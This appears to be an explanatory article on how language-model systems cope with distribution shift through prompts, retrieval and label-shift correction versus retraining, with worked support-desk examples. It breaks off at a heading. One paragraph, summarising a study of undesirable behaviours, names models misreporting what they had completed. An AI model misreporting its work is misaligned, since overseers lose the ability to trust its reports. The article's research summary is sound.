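# Adapting language-model systems to distribution shift without retraining: what prompts and retrieval can and cannot do

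## What is distribution shift, and what can be changed without retraining?

A large language model learns from text during training and stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. When developers build a system on such a model, the data they use to build or test it may differ from the data it meets in use. This difference is called distribution shift. The earlier data form the source distribution, and the later data form the target distribution.

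When a shift hurts performance, operators can either retrain the model or change the text supplied with each query. Retraining here means any change to the model's weights after the shift, from a small add-on to full training. The second option leaves the weights alone (a frozen model) and changes the instructions, worked examples, fetched documents, or notes from earlier tasks that accompany the query. Editing a prompt takes minutes and is easy to undo, but whether it can replace retraining depends a good deal on what has changed.

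### What can change

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances runs a support assistant on a language model. The assistant assigns each incoming ticket a category, such as complaint, technical question or refund request, and drafts a reply. Its developers tested it on last year's tickets. If x is a ticket and y is the right output, then p(x) describes which tickets arrive and how often, and p(y) describes how often each output is the right one. The conditional distribution p(y | x) describes how likely each output is to be right for a given ticket, and p(x | y) describes what tickets with a given right output look like.

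| Shift | In the support queue | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The company launches a smart thermostat | p(x) | p(y \| x) |
| Label shift | Complaints surge after the holidays | p(y) | p(x \| y) |
| Concept shift | The refund window shrinks from 30 days to 14 | p(y \| x) | often p(x) |

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the right answer to any given input unchanged. A report of a lost wireless connection is a technical question in both March and May, so a perfect assistant would need no adapting. A real one may still fail, because its documents never mention thermostats or because it relied on cues that only worked for kettles. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) write that models often have the second problem, learning correlations that hold in the training sample and missing the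 features that actually determine the answer. Covariate shift can also occur without new products. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) treat ordinary differences in what people ask, between months and between groups of users, as covariate shift, and they measured large drops in performance from it.

Label shift is a change in how often each answer is the correct one, while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. It suits cases where the answer produces the input. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of pneumonia, which causes a cough, so an outbreak makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms. In the support queue, a grievance similarly causes an angry ticket. For the refund decision, however, the facts in the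 ticket determine the answer, so an assistant can face both kinds of problem in the same message.

Concept shift means that the right answer to the same input has changed. For example, the old policy allowed a customer to return a toaster after 20 days, but the new one doesn't. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change of loan policy as a common example. The tickets may look the same as before, so a company that monitors only its inputs can miss the change.

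According to *Shift Happens* (2021), concept shift is generally hard to adapt to because the relationship between input and answer has changed in an unknown way. This describes a classifier that learns only from labelled data fairly well, but it fits the refund case less well, because the company knows how the rule changed and a language model can take the new written policy as input. Concept shifts are harder to adapt to when nobody has written them down, as when supervisors quietly start granting late refunds to regular customers.

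The definitions in the table overlap. Label shift usually changes p(y | x) too, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes. When complaints become more common, for example, an ambiguous ticket is more likely to be a complaint. The term "concept shift" is therefore best kept for changes in p(y | x) that the new label frequencies alone cannot explain. Covariate and label shift can also overlap. If every ticket were unambiguous, a surge of complaints would meet both definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids this by counting a case as covariate shift only if p(x | y) also changes.

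This matters because the remedy differs. Suppose the queue fills with tickets that read "still waiting for my order", and that before the change 30% of such tickets were complaints. If more people now write this way, the figure is still 30%. If complaints in general have become more common, it is higher. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) holds that, under its assumptions, it is impossible to tell from data alone which of the two has happened. Lipton and colleagues make the broader point that correcting a model without labels from the target distribution requires an assumption about what stayed the same. An operator therefore has to bring in outside knowledge or have someone label a sample of new tickets.

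### Correcting for a surge of complaints

If label shift is the right diagnosis, part of the repair is arithmetic. In 2002 Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem when p(x | y) is unchanged. Multiply the old probability of each category by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale so that the results sum to one:

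new p(y | x) = old p(y | x) × [new p(y) / old p(y)] ÷ (the sum of the same product over all categories)

Say complaints rise from 10% of tickets to 40%, and the assistant gives some ticket a 0.30 chance of being a complaint. With only two categories, complaint and everything else, odds make the sum easy:

- The ticket's old odds of being a complaint are 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43.
- The overall odds of a complaint were 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11 and are now 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67, six times as high.
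- The ticket's new odds are 0.43 × 6 ≈ 2.57.
- The new probability is 2.57 / (1 + 2.57) ≈ 0.72.

Counting tickets gives the same result. Of 100 tickets like this one, 30 used to be complaints and 70 were not. With six times as many complaints and the same number of other tickets, 180 of 250 are now complaints, or 0.72. If the company sends a ticket to a human whenever it is more likely than not to be a complaint, the threshold on the old score drops from 0.5 to about 0.14.

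This correction works only if the surge is spread across all kinds of complaint. If every extra complaint concerns late deliveries, a ticket about a billing error is no more likely to be a complaint than before. Its probability of being a complaint should stay at 0.30, but the correction would raise it to 0.72. The correction also cannot handle a category that did not exist before the shift, because the old frequency in the ratio is zero.

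The new rate is often unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data using expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard iterative procedure. In the example, one would start from 10%, correct the probability for every ticket, take the average as the new rate, and repeat until the rate settles. They tested this on artificial data, using a small neural network trained on two equally common classes and test sets in which one class made up only 10% of cases. EM estimated the rate at 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true rate. The method depends on the original probabilities being roughly right. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes an estimator that tolerates weaker calibration but still needs a reasonably accurate classifier.

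Current models do not always meet that condition. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) opens with a similar case, a bank's message router that meets a surge of complaints. The researchers tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns probabilities over a list of options, on five public datasets resampled to simulate label shift. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. EM produced a small but significant reduction in this error on only two datasets, the ones where it was highest to begin with. On hate-speech classification, the error under shift fell from 0.271 to 0.254. It fell to 0.071 when the researchers first recalibrated Jev on a few hundred or thousand labelled examples from before the shift and then ran EM, a far larger improvement than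 EM achieved alone.

The right "old rate" for the formula depends on the model. A classifier trained on the company's own tickets has learned their 10% complaint rate, but a general-purpose model has never seen those tickets. For the old rate, Iqbal and colleagues used the model's average prediction on unlabelled earlier examples. When they used the true class frequencies instead, EM gave every untrained model a larger error on the two badly calibrated datasets than no correction did.

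### Context and weights

The label-shift correction works on the system's output and touches nothing inside it. It needs category probabilities, and it cannot improve the wording of a reply. For everything else the operators must change how the system produces its answers. That behaviour can be written as

p(y | x, c; θ)

where x is the ticket, c is the context (everything else the model reads) and θ is the weights. This p describes the system, whereas the p(y | x) of the earlier definitions describes the world. A shift leaves a gap between them, and adaptation tries to close it. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, draw the consequence: for a fixed architecture, new experience can influence behaviour only through the context or through the weights.

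Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, survey the many components that go into c. Four matter most here:

- Instructions, which operators write by hand or leave to prompt optimisation, an automatic search for wording that scores well on a set of examples.
- Demonstrations, meaning worked examples such as a ticket with its correct reply. In-context learning (ICL) is a frozen model's use of these or of past experience.
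- Retrieved documents. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant text for each query, for instance the current refund policy, so c differs from ticket to ticket.
- Stored experience: a record of the system's own earlier attempts and how they turned out.

Other methods change θ. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on tickets paired with the desired replies. LoRA fine-tunes with fewer resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that LoRA updates under 1% of the parameters. It still counts as retraining, because the added matrices are used in computing every answer. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt. In a variant called GRPO, the model drafts several replies to the same ticket, and training makes the drafts that score above the group's average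 more likely and the others less likely. If all the drafts score the same, the model learns nothing from them.

In self-distillation, the model is its own teacher. One copy is given better information, and training moves the outputs of a copy without it closer to the first copy's. Mirtaheri and colleagues give the teacher copy a successful attempt at the same task or, if there is none, the feedback on a failed one. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses a different teacher, the model from before the latest round of training, which discourages the new version from drifting too far.

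A fact can be put in the prompt or trained into the weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) directly compares the original model answering a question with the fact in its prompt to a model that has been trained on the fact and gets only the question. For the support assistant, the fact might be "refunds close after 14 days" and the question a customer's ticket about the toaster. Context can be used immediately, but its length is limited, so each added fact leaves less room for others, and the model has to process it on every call. Facts stored in the weights take up no room in the prompt, but weights are harder to change, and an update that helps with one task can damage performance on another.

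A few methods are hard to classify as either changing the context or retraining the model. "Soft" prompts, which *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) compares with LoRA, are strings of numbers that take the place of words in the context. Finding them requires training, but the model stays frozen. Test-time training updates weights while the system is in use, so it counts as retraining, even if the update is discarded before the next input, as in one method tested in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*. Retraining a retriever while the model stays frozen changes only which documents reach c, so it belongs with the context methods, even though part of the system has been trained.

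### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose a company changed its refund policy a month ago and has since collected 300 tickets, each with a reply that a supervisor approved. It wants to know whether to put some of them in the prompt or fine-tune on them. A fair comparison must use the same base model and the same data for both methods, and test them on tickets from after the shift.

Researchers have often broken the first of these conditions. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) report that most studies before 2023 that found prompting more robust had compared a large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one. A typical pairing was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and RoBERTa-large, with 350 million. When they tested both methods on the same models with the same number of examples, the advantage of prompting mostly disappeared.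 Using the same base model is still not quite enough if the prompt suits only one of the models being compared. Iqbal and colleagues found that Tev1-4B, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B, beat its base by 10 points on financial sentiment when both used the format in which Tev1 had been trained. In a plain multiple-choice format, the base model scored 9.6 points higher than before, and Tev1's advantage disappeared.

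"The same data" has to include any data used to choose settings. In the label-budget experiments of Iqbal and colleagues, an adapter trained on 2,500 labelled examples narrowly overtook Jev on a 150-category task when a separate labelled set was used to choose which version of the adapter to keep. It did not overtake Jev when the examples for making that choice had to come out of the same 2,500. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, give both methods identical examples and compare each at its best settings. They attribute some earlier findings in favour of prompting to weak fine-tuning, which in one case was a single pass over the data. The form of the data can also differ. In its test on changed Wikipedia facts, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* gave the fine-tuning methods 500 question-and-answer pairs and the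 context-compression methods about 528 whole articles. The facts came from the same revisions, but picking them out of an article is harder.

Seegmiller and Preum train a model on conversations from earlier months and test it on prompts from a later month. They compare it with a second model whose training data include the later period. No test prompt appears in either model's training data. Mirtaheri and colleagues, whose system learns as it works, score each task before the system can learn from it. They measure every gain against a stateless baseline, which is the same system run on each task with no stored experience. The support company could similarly hold back its most recent 100 tickets for testing. It should also keep a set of older tickets whose answers have not changed, to check for forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier data after adapting to later data.

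Compute is harder to equalise. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* fixes a budget for each round of adaptation, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning uses a lot of compute once, during training, while a long prompt adds compute to every query. A company with fifty tickets a day could reasonably choose a different method from one with fifty thousand, even if both had the same accuracy figures.

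## How much does a shift hurt, and how can it be measured?

Before the support company chooses between a new prompt and retraining, it needs to know whether and how much the shift is hurting its assistant. Seegmiller and Preum tried to answer this question for real prompts with a framework called LENS.

### Real prompts, split by time, user and place

The prompts come from WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and shared in exchange for free access. Seegmiller and Preum kept the English conversations and took the first prompt and reply from each. They divided these by time, into 12 consecutive periods of equal size, which they call months; by user, into 8 groups based on how early people joined and how many prompts they sent per day; and by location, into 9 places, such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

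Each of the study's 192 settings paired training data from one slice with test prompts from another, such as Tokyo with California. In every setting, the study compared two fine-tuned versions of the same base model, one trained on the source slice and an "oracle" trained on the same amount of data from the target slice. Each training set held 10,000 prompts with their replies, or 5,000 for places, and all training used LoRA. Fine-tuning three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each of 27 source training sets produced 81 source models. The source model and the oracle each answered 100 test prompts per setting, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better or declared a tie.

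| What differs | Settings | Lost to oracle | Won | Tied | Lost, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% | 16% | 54% |
| User group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 9% | 98% |
| Place | 72 | 88% | 1% | 9% | 99% |

(The published rates add up to slightly less than 100%.)

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as a 73% average loss. That figure is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the oracle's reply, not a fall in accuracy. A model could lose 73% of comparisons with replies so slightly worse that a customer might not notice.

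The 73% should be compared with about 43%, the share of comparisons that each of two equally good models would lose at these tie rates. Such models would split the comparisons that don't end in a tie, so each would lose about 41% of the comparisons for time and 45% of the others. The result for time is only about 4 points worse than this baseline, while the results for user groups and places are more than 40 points worse. The baseline is calculated rather than measured, because Seegmiller and Preum did not run a control comparing two oracles trained on different samples from the same target.

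The small gap for time may understate how much time matters. The oracle for month 7 was trained on a random sample of months 0 to 7, so only about an eighth of its data came from month 7, and much of the rest came from the same period as the other model's training data. The user-group and place settings have no such overlap.

The results for groups and places are lopsided enough to warrant some suspicion. General model quality can't explain them, because every pair of groups or places appears in both directions. Repetition is a more likely contributor. Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of prompts and found that heavy users often sent variations on one template, so the oracle may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts from the same people, though never on the exact prompts. They also told GPT-4o to ignore the order of the two replies, but they report no check with the order swapped.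 The direction of the result is probably right, but its size may not carry over to a company whose new customers are less repetitive.

No model in the study had instructions, demonstrations or retrieved documents added to its prompt. LENS therefore shows that training on the target works better than training on something else, but not how much of the gap a better prompt would close. Each model also learned to follow instructions from a few thousand examples, whereas a company today would start from a model with far broader training.

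In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI had five of the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write new final replies to about 100,000 conversations from the same dataset, WildChat. They counted 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour and compared the rates with those in recent ChatGPT traffic. Although the conversations were two to three years old, the predicted rates for the three newest models were off by a factor of about three on average. That is imprecise, but the rates themselves ranged over four orders of magnitude. For six categories tied to agentic work, such as misreporting what the model had completed, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. These results don't contradict LENS, because failure rates are not the same as reply quality. They suggest that old prompts can remain useful for testing ordinary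 chat long after they stop resembling what users do with tools.

### Training on the past, working in the future

Every deployed system faces distribution shift over time. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, isolated the effect of time by training small models from scratch. They took three large collections of web text, together spanning 2013 to 2025, and trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each collection. They trained each model on about 8.2 billion tokens (word fragments), then tested it on text from every year.

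Some years are harder to predict than others, so they measured excess loss:

excess loss(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the error of a model trained on year s when it predicts text from year t. Subtracting L(t, t), the error of a model trained on year t, gives the error added by training on year s instead of year t.

In all three collections, this performance loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training and test data. The loss was larger when the model was trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one than the other way around, and deployed models always face later data. A developer who shuffles several years of tickets and splits them at random lets the model learn from tickets that are later than some of its test cases, and will tend to overestimate how well it will perform in deployment.

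Part of the drift reflects how the text was gathered. The sharpest change in all three collections came in 2017, when Common Crawl, their shared source, expanded the range of sites it covered. Also, 411 million parameters is tiny by current standards, so the curves are better evidence of a pattern than of how large a drop in performance a company should expect.

Larger models on practical tasks show smaller and less uniform effects. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on dated benchmarks and found that scores fell for more recent material in a citation-matching task but rose in a news question-answering task. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities. Using labelled examples from only the latest year, rather than the same number from all earlier years, raised accuracy on the next year's cases by 2.6 percentage points on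 average, a worthwhile gain but a much less striking figure than a 73% loss rate.

### Putting a number on the shift

All these results rely on judged replies or known answers. An operator usually has plenty of new inputs and few labels, so it is tempting to measure how far the inputs have moved and treat that as a warning. LENS does this mainly with MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed for comparing machine-written text with human text. It works in four steps:

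1. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content near each other.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the old and new embeddings together into groups.
3. Counting the members of each group gives one histogram for the old texts and one for the new.
4. MAUVE compares both histograms with blends of the two, and condenses the result into a score between 0 and 1.

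Suppose the support tickets form two clusters, orders and devices. Last year they split 50/50, and this month they split 90/10. An equal blend of the two is 70/30. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is 0.087 between last year's tickets and the blend, and 0.116 between this month's tickets and the blend. MAUVE converts each divergence d into exp(−c × d), where c is a scaling constant. With c = 5, as in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025), the results are 0.65 and 0.56, which are the coordinates of one point on a curve. Other blends, such as 80% old and 20% new, give the other points, and the area under the curve is the score. If the two splits matched, both coordinates would be 1 for every blend, and so would the area.

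Seegmiller and Preum compared 1,000 old prompts with 1,000 new ones in each setting. Random samples from the whole of WildChat scored 0.96 on average, the value expected with no shift. Comparisons between user groups scored 0.61, between time periods 0.54, and between places 0.05. Two other measures gave the same ranking of all four: BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and the Δ-score, which estimates how typical the new prompts are of the old ones. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was of little use. By that measure, the shift between user groups was smaller than the difference between random samples, perhaps because the models' pretraining had included so many kinds of text.

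Lower MAUVE tended to go with more losses within each of the three ways of splitting the data, but the relationship didn't hold from one split to another. The split by user group had the mildest shift by MAUVE but twice the loss rate of the split by time. Tokyo and California scored 0.54, the same as the average for the split by time, yet a model trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts. Overlap in the time oracle's training data explains some of this, but an operator still couldn't tell from a MAUVE of 0.54 how much damage to expect.

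The score also depends on how one computes it. Pillutla and colleagues found it robust to such choices, and *Clustering and Median Aggregation* maintains that absolute values vary while rankings hold up. Later tests are less reassuring:

- In *Open CDLM* (2026), a comparison between two sets of real text scored 0.995 with 16 clusters and 0.931 with 64. For a set of 64 texts repeated until it filled 512 rows, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.02 over the same range. Heavy users' templates could have a similar, if weaker, effect.
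- Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, found that scores had not settled even with 5,000 samples. When they averaged the embeddings over all the words of a text, as LENS does, corrupting 10% of the text was enough to push MAUVE close to zero, after which it barely distinguished moderate damage from severe.

The score of 0.05 between places may therefore be near the bottom of the scale, which makes it good evidence that the prompts differ but weak evidence of how much. For monitoring, it makes sense to fix every MAUVE setting in advance and compare each month's score with the scores between random splits of the company's older tickets.

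### What the inputs cannot reveal

Even a perfect version of MAUVE would compare only the inputs, so it could miss a concept shift such as the shorter refund window. It could also raise a false alarm, because a new product can change the tickets greatly without causing more mistakes. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), engineers rely on measures of input drift even though these correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

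In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that no statistical method can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data from the old data and the new inputs alone, even with complete knowledge of both. The method must also assume enough about the shift to determine the new p(y | x), which is the quantity that concept shift changes.

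Their own practical method relies on such an assumption. If the assistant was right on 85% of the old labelled tickets, the method finds the confidence level that 85% of those tickets exceeded, then estimates current accuracy as the share of new tickets above that level. On image and text datasets from before the current generation of models, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But after the refund change, the assistant would be as confident as before in approving a return made on day 20, so the estimate would stay at 85%.

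An estimate of a model's performance that relies on a wrong assumption about the shift can be less accurate than assuming nothing has changed. Leest and colleagues studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service, and estimated its F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1. Their first estimator gave more weight to old labelled cases that resembled the new inputs, which is valid only under covariate shift. Its estimates were off by 0.01 on average when users really had become less active, but by 0.16 when a simulated database fault recorded half of the users as inactive. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.09 in the second case. In a support queue, shorter tickets could similarly mean that customers are writing less or that a broken web form is cutting off their text.

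Some changes may not show up in the embeddings at all. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) is about information that a human reader can see in a text but a language model fails to capture. LENS computes MAUVE from the tested model's own embeddings, so a shift in such information would not change the score.

### How many labels it takes

The dependable alternative is to have people label a random sample of tickets from before and after the suspected shift. Let a₁ be the accuracy before and a₂ the accuracy after. The number of tickets needed in each sample is roughly

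n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] ÷ (a₁ − a₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 85% to 80%:

n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 900

So the company needs about 900 labelled tickets from before the shift and 900 from after it. At fifty tickets a day, the second batch takes 18 days to arrive. Detecting a 10-point fall would take only about 250 tickets in each batch, but detecting a 2-point fall would take about 5,300. With just 100 tickets in each batch, the company would detect the five-point fall about 15% of the time.

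If the company already has many thousands of labelled older tickets, it knows its old accuracy almost exactly and needs only about 430 new labels. Those older tickets should be fairly recent. Thomas and colleagues used past scores to predict how 19 open models would do in the following year on 12 dated datasets. Predictions based on the average of all earlier years were off by a mean of 3.1 points, compared with 2.0 for predictions based on the latest year alone.

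Comparing two remedies also takes fewer labelled tickets than detecting a shift, because both remedies can answer the same tickets. Suppose only the fine-tuned model is right on 10% of tickets, and only the prompted model is right on another 5%. About 470 labelled tickets would then be enough to detect the five-point difference with the same power.

Testing the cases a shift is likely to affect reduces the number of labels needed the most. If returns made between day 15 and day 30 account for 6% of tickets, and the new policy reduces the assistant's accuracy on them from 85% to zero, overall accuracy falls by about five points. Detecting that drop with a random sample takes 900 new labels, whereas ten labelled tickets about such returns would make the problem obvious.

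## Why can examples in a prompt change a model's behaviour, and where does that stop?

With ten labelled tickets, the company can tell that its assistant still applies the old 30-day refund window. If it also put those tickets into the prompt, each with a reply that a supervisor approved, the assistant would often start to turn down late returns, even though its weights were unchanged. The two main explanations of how this works differ on which shifts a prompt can handle.

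### Recognising a rule or learning one

In 2021 Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. The model has met many tasks in training, and the demonstrations are evidence about which of them it now faces. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, call this "skill recognition". If D stands for the demonstrations and s for a possible rule, then

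p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, s) × p(s | x, D)

where the sum runs over every rule the model already represents. The answer is a weighted average of what each known rule would give, and a rule gets more weight the better it explains the demonstrations.

Suppose that before reading any examples the model favours the familiar 30-day rule over a 14-day rule by 99 to 1. Each demonstration is a refund refused on day 20. That could happen under the old rule too, perhaps because the customer had broken the toaster, but say it is four times as likely under the new one. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds of the new rule by four:

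| Demonstrations | Odds, new rule to old | Probability of the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 4 : 99 | 4% |
| 2 | 16 : 99 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 : 99 | 39% |
| 4 | 256 : 99 | 72% |
| 5 | 1,024 : 99 | 91% |

The new rule becomes more likely than not at the fourth example. A refund granted on day 5 would not help distinguish the rules, because both allow it, so the choice of examples matters as much as their number. The calculation also counts each ticket as independent evidence, so it would overstate the evidence from ten near-copies of one ticket.

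A few examples can overturn even a strong prior. If the new rule started with a probability of one in a million, ten examples of the same kind would make it more likely than not. But if it started at zero, no number of examples would raise it.

The rival account, which Mao and colleagues call "skill learning", is that training has given the network a general learning procedure, which it runs on the examples in each prompt. The standard candidate is least squares, which takes inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ and finds the coefficients w that minimise Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)². If there are ten unknown coefficients and no noise, ten varied examples determine them exactly, whether or not the model was trained on a similar task.

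The accounts make different predictions under distribution shift. A model that only recognises familiar rules should adapt to one of them after a few examples, but if the correct rule is new, it should apply the nearest familiar rule instead. A model with a learning procedure should need more examples, but with them it should learn any rule that the procedure can express.

Both can be right about different models. Mao and colleagues describe experiments from 2023 in which Raventós and colleagues trained networks on sets of linear functions. Networks trained on a small set behaved like the Bayesian estimator, and those trained on a larger set behaved like least squares. A single model can also learn both solutions in turn during training. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), a learner trained on 16 tasks first learned their average, then approximated a general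 solution, and finally memorised the tasks.

### Outside the training tasks

Nobody has a full list of the tasks in a commercial model's training data, so the cleanest tests use small transformers trained from scratch only on linear regression. Each prompt contains input-output pairs that follow one hidden rule, y = w·x, and the network must predict the output for a new input.

In an early test, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, trained transformers on ten-dimensional inputs centred on zero, then moved the centre to 2 in every dimension (a "mild" shift) or to 4 (a "severe" one). The transformers got gradually worse under the mild shift and lost the ability to learn from the examples under the severe one. Even the mild shift was large, since it moved the centre by 6.3 units, while training inputs typically lay about 3.2 units from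 the origin. But true least squares would have coped with either shift when there was no noise, so the transformers had evidently learned something that matched it only near the inputs they had seen.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, changed the rules instead. They fixed the length of w at one, so that every task was a point on a sphere. They trained each network only on tasks within some angle of a chosen pole and tested it on tasks from the rest of the sphere, using prompts of 50 examples.

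Networks trained on tasks from a region extending less than about 120° from the pole did well inside that region and worse outside it. When the training region extended about 120° or more, they did equally well on all tasks, including those almost directly opposite the pole. Noise in the outputs raised this threshold to about 135°. Changing the number of layers or dimensions did not change the threshold.

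In a further 480 networks, Goddard and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048, as well as their variety. Networks trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks from the region they were trained on, and those trained on many similar tasks generalised only within that region. Generalising beyond it required both a large number of tasks and a wide spread over the space.

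This is hard to explain by recognition alone. A Bayesian estimator whose prior covers only the training region can never produce an estimate outside that region, and the transformers beat that estimator on distant tasks. On familiar tasks with short prompts, however, the specialised networks did better than least squares. A strong prior helps on familiar tasks when examples are scarce, but it gets in the way on new tasks.

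The 120° threshold also covers more of the task space than the angle suggests. On a ten-dimensional sphere, the region within 120° of a pole makes up about 94% of the surface. The networks did generalise to tasks very unlike any they had seen, but only after training on tasks sampled from most of the space.

Goddard and colleagues classify a new w as a special kind of covariate shift. It resembles concept shift because the right output for a given x changes, but the right output given both x and the examples is still whatever the linear rule behind those examples implies. The same distinction explains why a prompt can help after the refund change. The right reply to a toaster ticket is different now, but "decide as these approved replies do" is as good an instruction as it was before. Goddard and colleagues note that earlier studies found transformers largely failed when the relationship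 between the right output and the combination of x and the examples changed between training and testing.

*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the extra error on new tasks grows at most linearly with a measure of their distance from the training tasks. This is reassuring about small shifts, but an operator cannot compute the distance for a model whose training data are secret, so the theorem is little help in recognising whether a shift is small.

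### Inside a language model

Language models learn from text, and their tasks are not points on a sphere. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced what happens when three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters label sentences with invented words. After a dozen lines in which complaints end in "bar" and compliments in "foo", the models label a new complaint "bar", an association they cannot have memorised. The work falls to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text:

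1. At each label in the prompt, about twenty heads write in the class of the sentence before it, such as "complaint".
2. At the end of the prompt, the network works out the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety heads compare that class with the ones stored at the labels, and copy out the labels that match.

Gao and Gao checked this by editing prompts and copying the model's internal activity from one version into another. In prompts with six demonstrations, replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class divided the odds of the right label by about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the odds by only 8%. The sentence's class therefore affected the answer far more than anything else the models had stored about it.

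The model therefore forms a new association between the label and a class already represented in its weights. By analogy, demonstrations could link a refusal to "returned after day 14" if the model already picks out the number of days in a ticket, but they would be less likely to work if the new policy depended on a distinction the model doesn't make. This remains a guess for anything as complicated as drafting a reply, because the circuit covers only short labelling prompts with two classes.

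When Gao and Gao used the classes' ordinary names as labels, part of the preference still followed the words' usual meanings, and that part lay outside the circuit. So a company that redefines its "complaint" category might do better to rename it.

Outdated examples can be worse than none. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026) compares correct, flipped and missing labels on five tasks about short chains of amino acids, using three language models and two other systems. Flipped labels did more damage than missing ones in 22 of 25 combinations of model and task, with an average loss of 0.43 for flipped labels and 0.22 for missing ones. After the refund change, last year's approved replies are in effect flipped labels for every return between day 15 and day 30.

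Real models also improve less smoothly with more examples than the refund table shows. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) listed 86 million short programs and calculated exactly what a Bayesian learner should conclude from a few of a program's inputs and outputs. They then tested language models, including frontier systems, in 105 configurations. The models answered up to 92% of queries correctly, but as they saw more examples, they lost one task they had already solved for every two they gained. The Bayesian learner lost one for every nine it gained, and always recovered it.

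The models might have started from a different prior, since nobody told them which programs to expect. Ozelim and Zenil limit this defence by noting that a Bayesian learner that initially gives the truth a probability of w can lose at most log₂(1/w) bits over a whole sequence of predictions. The models lost more than ten bits in 87% of about 24,000 sequences, so a Bayesian learner with the same losses would have initially given the truth a probability below 1 in 1,024. Such a prior is possible, but it makes the Bayesian account a loose description of these models at best. In practice, adding a fifth demonstration may undo the improvement from the first four, so the company should test the exact prompt it plans to use.

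### Is the prior locked?

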